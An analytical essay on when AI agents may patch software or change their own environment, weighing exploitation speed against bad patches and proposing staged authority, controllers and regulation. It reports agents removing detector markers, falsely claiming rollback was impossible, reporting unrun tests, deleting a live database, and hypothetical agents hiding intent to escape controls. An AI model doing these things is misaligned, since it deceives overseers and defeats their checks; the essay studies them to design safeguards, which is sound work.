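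Agents may not need to edit their own code to improve. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) describes simple agents that add to a shared collection of notes. On four benchmarks, they solved more tasks than the compared systems that used the same family of models, and at the lowest reported cost. Notes are easier to read than code, but limiting an agent to changing its notes may not keep it safe. Shao and colleagues' coding agent changed only its notes, and it stopped refusing nearly half of the harmful requests.

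These successful examples all come from benchmark tasks, where a bad agent could do little lasting harm. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that in live use, a rollback undoes only the effects its designers planned to reverse, so restoring an earlier version of the refund-granting agent would not recover the money it had paid out.

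## When is it safer to patch at once than to wait for a person?

A person who must approve every patch can stop some bad ones before they reach a live system, but the system stays broken or open to attack until that person responds. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what attackers are likely to do in the meantime and how many bad patches the person would catch.

### Attackers take days and owners take months

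The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. On average, three days passed between a flaw's publication and its exploitation, and 71% of the exploitation happened within a week, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the average for 2025 at minus seven days, which means attackers typically used a flaw a week before its patch came out (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026).

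A fast patch can still help after the first attack, because more attackers usually follow. Greig (2026) writes in *Google* that in February 2026, Google saw one group exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more groups exploit it by the seventh day. Patching after the first group's attack could have kept out the other five.

Most owners take much longer than three days to patch. The rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days for other flaws, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found a median of 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Those organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of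 those under attack, down from 38%, CyberScoop reports. The Moody's and Verizon figures come from different samples.

The backlog is also growing. Software makers and researchers published 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, by Google's count. Microsoft fixed 1,093 in its November release, up from an average of around 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft gives AI much of the credit for finding them.

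Attackers have AI too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) recounts an investigation by the security company GreyNoise. At the end of August, one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the total eventually reached 395. Ezra and Zhang write for an investment firm's newsletter, which is not a neutral source on the security market, but the case is specific enough to take seriously.

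The break-ins took seconds, but the flaws had been public for days. If the owners had a patch when the flaws became public, spending an afternoon reviewing it would have done no harm, but spending three months would have.

### Few flaws come under attack

Rapid7's three-day average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and these are rare. Google counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, while the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted more than 67,000 published by late September, a ratio of roughly one in 500. Of the 1,093 flaws in Microsoft's November release, the company knew of attacks on one. As in the 2016 contest, an owner who patches everything immediately mostly patches flaws that nobody was going to attack, but it is hard to know which ones those are.

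Rapid7 and Google disagree about how much AI has changed the exploitation of software flaws. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that an explosion in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized", because only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked mention AI as a working part of an attack. Google's researchers say that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. If the rate of the first eight months continues, 2026 will end with about two thirds more exploited flaws than 2025, which had 127. Neither figure is conclusive, because investigators may not be able to tell that an attacker used AI, and the number of exploited flaws could rise for other reasons.

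### The outages of November 2026

The case for waiting is that patches break things, and in November 2026 a good deal broke. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, list these failures among others:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | A hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
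| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US, for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transfers | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

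Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, gave a more specific reason for the NSA's outage. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, which runs many of the world's websites, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Clayton told Fox News that this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency's own account doesn't contradict him, since its staff could have installed the patches during scheduled maintenance.

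One official has publicly blamed one of these outages on urgent patching, but the evidence doesn't show that hurried patching caused the others. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link between the latest outages, and the companies said they had no evidence of one either. Nobody has said that JPMorgan's bug or Apple's update had anything to do with security.

Even in that case, haste may not have been the problem. The NSA's network failed at least 17 days after the PHP alert, so the agency had some time to test, though Clayton didn't say whether it did. Microsoft began installing its fix over the summer and saw no outage from the defect until November, so a rule making every owner wait 30 days would not have stopped the defect.

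### Where the two risks meet

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this dilemma into a model. As a patch gets older, other people install it and report problems, so the chance that it has an undiscovered fault falls. Meanwhile the chance of a break-in rises, because more attackers learn about the flaw and get tools to exploit it. Let $p_\text{fail}(t)$ and $p_\text{breach}(t)$ be these two chances $t$ days after the patch comes out. The expected costs are then

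$$c_\text{patch}(t) = p_\text{fail}(t)\,e_\text{recover} + e_\text{patch}$$

$$c_\text{no patch}(t) = p_\text{breach}(t)\,e_\text{breach}$$

Here $e_\text{patch}$ is the cost of installing the patch, $e_\text{recover}$ the cost of recovering from a bad one, and $e_\text{breach}$ the cost of recovering from a break-in. The owner should patch as soon as the first total is no larger than the second. If installation costs almost nothing and a break-in costs $C$ times as much as a bad patch, the rule shrinks to

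$$p_\text{fail}(t) \le C\,p_\text{breach}(t)$$

On a graph, this is the point where the falling curve meets the rising one.

To estimate the falling curve, Beattie and colleagues went through 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public database of security flaws. They found patches to assess for 112 of them. The makers later revised or withdrew 20 of these patches (18%). The median time before anyone announced a problem was 17.5 days, but one fault took 500 days to emerge. Of the 19 replacement patches, 3 needed replacing again.

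Beattie and colleagues recommend patching after either 10 or 30 days, when the record of resolved patches levels off and further waiting reveals fewer faults per day. These numbers don't come from the crossing point, because Beattie and colleagues had no usable data for the rising curve and told owners to estimate it themselves. Waiting 10 days is also not very safe. Half of the 20 faults were still unknown after 17 days, so on day 10 at least 9% of all the patches still had an unannounced problem.

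The total risk is lowest when one curve falls exactly as fast as the other rises, and not, as Beattie and colleagues say, where the curves cross. Suppose the chance of an undiscovered fault starts at 18% and halves every ten days, the chance of a break-in grows by one percentage point a day, and both are equally harmful. The total risk is then lowest after about three days, but the curves don't cross until after about nine.

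| Day of patching | Chance of a bad patch | Chance of a break-in first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 3% | 17.6% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 10% | 19.0% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 30% | 32.3% |

The curves cross between days 9 and 10, when the total is already higher than it would have been on day 0. The third day is the best time to patch, but it is only slightly better than patching at once. If the chance of a break-in grew by more than about 1.2 percentage points a day, there would be no reason to wait. The model is still a good way to think about the problem, but an owner who follows the crossing rule can wait too long.

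### How AI moves the curves

AI makes the risk of attack on unpatched software rise sooner and faster, at least for flaws that attackers choose to use. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a patched program to find where the mistake was. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have language models make this comparison than to look for unknown flaws. Publishing a fix therefore makes it more urgent for everyone to install it.

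AI affects the falling curve in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction. Better automatic testing could lower its starting point. But more patches arrive at once, and a bundle is only as good as its worst member. Suppose each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something on a particular company's computers. With 100 fixes, the chance of at least one breakage is about 10%. With 1,093 it is

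$$1 - 0.999^{1093} \approx 66\%$$

No company runs all the software that Microsoft patches, so the real figure for any one company should be lower, but a tenfold increase in fixes still requires far more testing. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) cites experts who warned that October's even larger release would strain corporate security teams.

The most important change may be to the curve's slope. In the model, a patch gets safer with age only because other people try it first. Beattie and colleagues note in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. When an AI system writes a patch for one company's own program, nobody else tries it first, so the patch is as risky on day 30 as it was on day 0 unless somebody has tested it or read it. Leaving it in a queue for a week without testing or review keeps the flaw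 open longer and doesn't make the patch any safer.

### What a human approver adds

Facebook's SapFix, announced in 2018, is an early example of a repair system that waits for a person. When automatic testing found a crash in one of Facebook's apps, SapFix tried undoing the change responsible, applying a standard type of fix or making small alterations to the faulty code. It then checked that the result compiled, the crash had gone and no new crashes had appeared. SapFix sent the patches that passed to an engineer and put none into the live apps without the engineer's approval.

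This division of labour is sensible because people who read patches closely catch problems that tests miss. The two experts did so in 46 of the 110 plausible patches that the simple agents wrote for the 2025 contest's flaws.

Reviewers make mistakes, though. The maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged, and other researchers had failed to catch the ten wrong patches that Ye and colleagues exposed. An approver will therefore let some bad patches through and hold up some good ones, even with plenty of time.

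Many of the people who approve patches are short of time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by early November 2026, Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found in open-source software had 37,966 entries, of which 217 were marked as fixed. The list had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Reading every entry, at half an hour each, would take one person more than nine years of full-time work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

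VulnCheck sells security information, and *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compared its figures with Anthropic's own and concluded that the numbers don't support part of its criticism. The list also leaves out whatever Anthropic's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, fix in their own software. But neither objection changes the volunteers' shortage of time.

Someone else can do much of the sorting before a maintainer sees any reports. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, an average of about 17 per project. A small team could plausibly read that many with care.

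Requests from an AI agent create a similar load inside a company. Suppose an agent asks permission for 50 actions a day and one in 100 is harmful. The approver would see a harmful request about once every two days, and approving everything unread would be right 99% of the time. On an ordinary day, neither the approver nor their manager would see any sign that the approver had stopped reading. Harmful requests may also look routine. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent described removing the markers as a change of format.

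In the best result from Team Atlanta's 2026 tests, one plausible patch in five was wrong. At that rate, if a careful reviewer caught 80% of the wrong patches and rejected 32% of the good ones, about 7% of the approved patches would be wrong. If a hurried reviewer caught 20% and rejected 5%, about 17% would be wrong. That is only slightly better than the 20% with no reviewer, and the system would still have to wait for the review.

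### How long a review is worth waiting for

These quantities can be put together. Let $w$ be the share of patches that are wrong, $g$ the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, $h$ the daily chance of a break-in while the system is unpatched, and $C$ the cost of a break-in relative to a bad patch, as before. The review prevents an expected loss of $wg$ and adds an expected loss of $hC$ for each day it takes. It is therefore worth waiting up to

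$$d = \frac{wg}{hC}$$

days. With one patch in five wrong, this gives:

| Situation | $h$ | $C$ | Careful reviewer ($g = 0.8$) | Hurried reviewer ($g = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known attacks | 0.1% | 1 | 160 days | 40 days |
| No known attacks, costly break-in | 0.1% | 10 | 16 days | 4 days |
| Active attacks | 5% | 1 | 3 days | 19 hours |
| Active attacks, costly break-in | 5% | 10 | 8 hours | 2 hours |

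The values of $h$ are guesses, and the formula ignores the good patches that a reviewer rejects. Counting them would shorten all the times. With these values, an active attack shortens the acceptable wait by a factor of 50, far more than any plausible difference between reviewers would. CISA also sets deadlines according to whether attackers are using a flaw. According to *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026), its deadline for the exploited Outlook flaw in Microsoft's November release was the end of the month. That gave federal agencies 20 days, which would be too long for a flaw like the one in the print-management program.

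How easily a patch can be undone affects $C$. If a rollback takes two minutes, a bad patch does little harm compared with a break-in, and the system might as well patch at once. If the patch changes stored data, a bad one can do more harm than a break-in. Beattie and colleagues give the example of a patch that corrupts files for a year before anyone notices, which could easily take more work to recover from than an attack. A person should review a patch that changes stored data even if attackers are active, and the owner can often gain time for the review by doing something easier to undo, such as blocking the requests that trigger the flaw.

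If better tests reduce $w$ from one wrong patch in five to one in 50, all the times in the table fall to a tenth of their length, because the reviewer has less to catch. Beattie and colleagues suggest installing a patch first on a copy of the system that no customer uses. Doing this 1,000 times a month would take a person a lot of work, but an automated system could do it for every patch. The tests would have to cover what users need from the program.

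The number of systems affects both the risk of patching at once and the risk of waiting. A hospital with ten identical servers can easily manage if a bad patch disables one, but losing all ten at once would stop its work. That favours patching one server immediately and the others over the next few hours. But if all ten hold the same patient records, an attacker needs only one of them, so the hospital gets little protection until it has patched the last. During an active attack, it may have to either patch the remaining servers before it knows whether the first still works properly or take them offline.

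## What should be required before an AI may change its own environment?

If nobody can read every patch in time, the operator has to decide beforehand which changes an agent may make alone. Each requirement below addresses a failure that has already happened. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that the failure is real and that the requirement would help.

| Failure | Requirement | Strength of evidence |
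|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish's patches lost more points than they saved | Compare each change with the do-nothing baseline | Strong for the 2016 contest, weaker for live services, where break-ins cost more |
| An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its detector needed | Keep tests, monitors, logs and permissions where the agent can't write to them | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
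| Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible | Measure results without relying on the agent's account | Strong: Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reported tests it had never run |
| Mechanical Phish patched the same service in successive rounds, with downtime each time | Limit the number and rate of changes | Moderate: one contest, plus the arithmetic of delayed measurements |
| Cloudflare sent a faulty file to its whole network at once | Stage each change | Strong for faults that appear quickly, weak for those that stay hidden for months |
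| AWS had no established procedure for recovering EC2's leases | Prove that reversal works before making the change | Moderate: well-documented outages, but no figures on how much rehearsal helps |
| Two AWS programs undermined each other's updates and erased DynamoDB's addresses | Put one party in charge of loops that can change the same thing | Strong on the cause, but nobody has counted such conflicts |
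| An agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of it | Require a person's approval for anything irreversible | Strong on the harm, moderate on the remedy, because hurried reviewers miss bad requests |

The do-nothing baseline should come from an unchanged copy running at the same time under the same load, because traffic and attackers vary from day to day. Price and colleagues report that one system in the 2016 final replaced working attacks with generic ones at least twice, and the new attacks failed to score. The operator also has to know how much a measurement varies when nothing has changed. The contest's organisers could not get repeatable timings until they moved all their infrastructure to a different operating system and tuned it. An easier precaution is to compare the unchanged system with itself a few times and ignore any improvement smaller than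 the differences between those runs.

The limit on how often an agent may change its environment should depend on how long a fault takes to show up. If that takes a day and the agent makes 20 changes a day, the operator has 20 possible causes to check when something breaks, and some of the later changes may depend on the bad one. If the agent makes only one change a day, there is usually one possible cause to check.

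The one party in charge of changes has to prevent two programs from writing at once. It also has to repeat any check at the moment of the change, as the AWS outage showed.

"Irreversible" should cover anything the operator can't undo, including deleting data, making payments, messaging customers and leaking passwords. A change also counts as irreversible if nobody has tested the method for undoing it.

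### How an agent could earn more authority

An agent could start with no right to install anything and gain that right for one kind of change at a time. Suppose it has made $n$ independent changes and none did any harm. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

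$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, it takes about 300 changes without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A single failure among those changes raises the upper bound on the rate by more than half.

| Changes | Harmful ones | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
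| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

At 50 changes a week, a failure rate of 1% means a bad change every two weeks. That may be acceptable if a rollback takes two minutes, but not if each failure deletes customers' data. One reasonable scheme for reversible changes has three stages:

1. The agent proposes changes, and a person reads each one before installation.
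2. After 100 clean changes of one kind, later changes of that kind go in without prior approval, and a person reads them the same day.
3. After 300, a person reads a random tenth of them.

The numbers are a matter of judgement. The third stage saves the most work, but a decline takes longer to notice. If the agent makes 50 changes a week and 5% of them go wrong, a reader who samples five has only a 23% chance of seeing a bad one that week. Automatic monitoring therefore has to continue at every stage. A harmful change should move the agent back a stage, and an attempt to alter a check should return it to the first stage.

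The rule of three sets too low a bound on the failure rate when the changes are alike. Suppose 300 changes consist of 30 kinds, each made ten times, and each kind either always works or always fails. The record contains only 30 independent trials, so the bound is 10% rather than 1%. Hidden faults also make a record look better than it is. Microsoft's July fix, for example, would have counted as clean for more than three months.

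The formula also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. In Shellphish's tests, fewer than 2% of patches failed, but in the 2016 final Mechanical Phish withdrew 17 of 78. If the true rate had still been 2%, the chance of 17 or more withdrawals would have been less than one in a trillion, so bad luck can't explain the difference. The final used new programs and DARPA's measurements. More tests on the old programs would only have made the team more confident in an estimate that didn't hold in the final.

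A record should therefore apply only to the model, tools, workload and kind of change that produced it. A new model shouldn't inherit its predecessor's record, given how GPT-6 Astra differed from GPT-5.6 Sol on safety research.

### An agent that wants to repair its own tool server

Suppose an agent works through a tool server, a program that runs its commands and fetches its files. The server has a memory leak: it keeps taking memory without releasing it. It uses 2 of its 8 gigabytes at the start and another 50 megabytes each hour, so it will fail after about five days. The agent finds the cause and sets out to fix it.

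The first step is to establish what happens if nobody installs the fix. With the memory leak, restarting the server every night clears the memory and interrupts work for 20 seconds, so the leak is a nuisance and there is plenty of time to test the fix.

The operator divides authority among the agent, a person and a controller. The controller, a small program on a separate machine, installs and removes versions according to fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

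| Part of the system | Agent | Controller | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy of the tool server | Edits it freely | Creates and deletes it | No action needed |
| Live tool server | Proposes a patch | Installs the patch in stages and can restore the old version | Approves any patch that affects logging or stored data |
| Tests, memory monitor and stored logs | Reads some results | Runs the tests and reads the monitor | Makes any edits |
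| Permissions and the controller itself | No access | Enforces the permissions | Makes edits with a second person's agreement |

Suppose the leaking memory holds records of the agent's own tool calls. The server should write each record to the log and then release the memory, but it skips the second step. The correct patch releases the memory once the record is in the log. A simpler patch discards the records as they arrive. This stops the leak and every tool still works, but the operator loses the log of what the agent does.

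Either patch would pass a test of the tools and the memory, so the controller makes 1,000 test calls and counts the entries that reach the log. The simpler patch fails this check. The correct patch also affects logging, so a person has to approve it, and the nightly restarts continue until then.

Before installing the patch, the controller replays a day's recorded requests on the test copy and compares the answers from the old and new versions. It then tests the rollback by running the new version for a while, restoring the old one and checking that the old one can read whatever the new one saved. It rejects the patch if the rollback or any other test fails, or if the patch changes files outside the tool server.

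The first stage sends 5% of live requests to a patched server. If the tool server normally handles 2,000 requests an hour, the patched one receives 100 an hour, or 2,400 a day. If all of them succeed, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.13%, provided those requests are typical.

The patch's effect on memory is harder to judge. The leak grows with the number of requests, so a test server handling 5% of them would gain only 2.5 megabytes an hour even without the patch. The main server gains 50, so comparing the two would make any patch seem to work. The controller therefore needs a second test server that runs the old version on another 5% of the requests. If the patch works, after a day the old version should have gained about 60 megabytes and the patched one almost none. The nightly restart is a competing loop that would erase this evidence, so the controller suspends it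 on both test servers until the comparison ends.

The agent keeps using the old version throughout, since a bad patch could otherwise leave it without the tools to report a problem. The controller restores the old version without a request from the agent if the patched server's memory grows as fast as the unpatched server's, if its errors increase or if it fails to respond for a minute. It also does so if the monitor stops sending measurements, because the patch could have broken the monitor's connection.

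The operator could reduce the need for approval by moving the log to a separate program that every tool call passes through. Later repairs to the tool server would then not change the log, and the agent could earn permission to make them without a person reading each one first.

### What existing rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the closest existing model. A company that sells a medical device containing AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan might include retraining software that reads medical scans to work with another make of scanner.

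Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what they should contain, although the guidance itself is not binding. The current edition dates from August 2025, and the FDA's 2025 edition still asks for a description of the changes, a method for testing and installing them, and an assessment of their effects. Several details in the 2024 edition match the requirements in the table:

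- A plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes.
- The company should keep test data separate from the data it uses to develop the software, and prevent access to the test data during development.
- If a change fails its tests and the company can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not install the change.
- Altering the plan itself will generally require a new FDA review.

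The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a company compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a loss of up to 1% each time, 20 changes could each pass and together reduce performance by 18%.

A company with a poor record can lose this freedom. The FDA will reject a plan from a manufacturer that has failed to follow the rules for controlling its designs, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change FDA's Final Predetermined Change Control Plan PCCP Guidance Ditches ML* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the 2025 edition of the guidance also covers monitoring in real use and rollback plans.

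An agent that repairs software can't list its patches in advance, because it doesn't know what will break. Its plan would have to specify limits, such as which files it may edit and what a patch must leave unchanged. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and suggests that companies define "boundaries or guardrails" for those changes. This part of the guidance is the most relevant to agents but also the least developed.

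The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. These must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

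*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that the Act treats a modification as substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidelines, still in preparation in June 2026, should also consider changes to system prompts, the software around an agent, safety filters and human oversight, several of which an agent in a high-risk system could make in an afternoon.

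For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define what the first assessment covers. A provider could therefore approve its own broad plan and then decide that a later change falls within it, although the authorities can still investigate. The FDA provides a stronger safeguard by reviewing a plan before the company can use it.

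CERRE also describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider installs a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may now perform worse because its makers tested it with the old estimates. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. An agent's operator should therefore also test the programs that depend on whatever the agent changes.

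The European Union's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Omnibus did not change the rule on substantial modification. Many agents that maintain software, such as one that looks after an online shop, will probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

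Under the Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes legally responsible as its provider. CERRE thinks this rule fits agents poorly, because an agent might start doing high-risk work that no one chose for it, and the Act doesn't make clear who is then responsible.

Ordinary security rules are broader. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, Special Publication 800-53. Revision 5 (2020) calls for organisations to review proposed changes for their effects on security and privacy, approve or reject them, and record the decision. Other controls restrict who can make changes and protect logs from tampering. Together, these controls cover much of the table, but each organisation decides which kinds of change need review, and NIST sets no number of clean changes after which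 a program could act alone.

AI laboratories' policies mostly don't address when an AI may change its own environment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets capability thresholds for whole models, including for improving AI systems, and requires safeguards once a model reaches them. It doesn't determine whether an agent may install a particular patch. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) comes closer. By default, its coding agent, Claude Code, can read files but must ask before it modifies code or systems. Users can give it standing permission for routine tasks, with no set number of good changes required first.

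### Do the rules remove the benefit of autonomy?

Requiring a person to review every change would waste most of the time these agents save. If an agent makes 200 changes a month and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 50 hours. If a person reviews only the changes that are irreversible or affect a check, and there are 20 of those, the reviews take five hours. The controller can handle the other 180 at any hour, including at night.

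These requirements do remove some of the benefit. Staging delays good patches as well as bad ones, which could be harmful during an attack. The operator can reduce that harm by approving a few reversible emergency measures in advance, such as blocking the requests that trigger a flaw. An agent may also lose its best chances to improve. A ban on edits to repair machinery would have ruled out most of the gain that *Hyperagents* found on a new task. The operator therefore has good reason to allow such edits in an isolated test environment and bring the results into live use as an ordinary, reviewed change.

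Preventing an agent from changing its own checks seems to limit it much less. The agents in the main *Hyperagents* experiments improved without any control over how the system scored them. An agent needs to edit its own tests only when they are wrong, and it can report that to a person instead.

### Can a capable agent get round them?

A rule that exists only as an instruction is easy to break, as Replit's agent showed. Without the password to the live database, it couldn't have deleted the data. Another machine can enforce most of the requirements in the table the same way, through permissions.

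But permissions depend on software, and software has flaws that AI agents are increasingly good at finding. Suppose three barriers each stop 90% of attempts to get past them. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. An agent that can try 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If the operator suspends the agent after its first blocked attempt, the chance stays near 0.1%. Some of these attempts will be innocent mistakes, so suspension will sometimes interrupt useful work, but that does far less harm than allowing 999 further tries. The calculation also fails if the barriers share a weakness. For example, one administrator's password, left in a file like the token in the PocketOS case, might get the agent past all three.

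A track record gives little protection against an agent that deliberately behaves well until it has more authority. The rule of three only works if failures are accidents that happen at a steady rate, but such an agent would choose when to fail. So no number of clean changes should give an agent control of its own checks or permission to take irreversible actions alone.

These rules should work well against mistakes and fairly well against shortcuts like the removed markers. They can't guarantee much against an agent that is trying to escape its restrictions and is better at finding flaws in the controller than its makers are at removing them. The operator has to limit the damage such an agent could do by keeping it away from live services, payment systems and other people's passwords. A backup on a disconnected disk remains safe even if every permission check fails, because no command can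 reach it.
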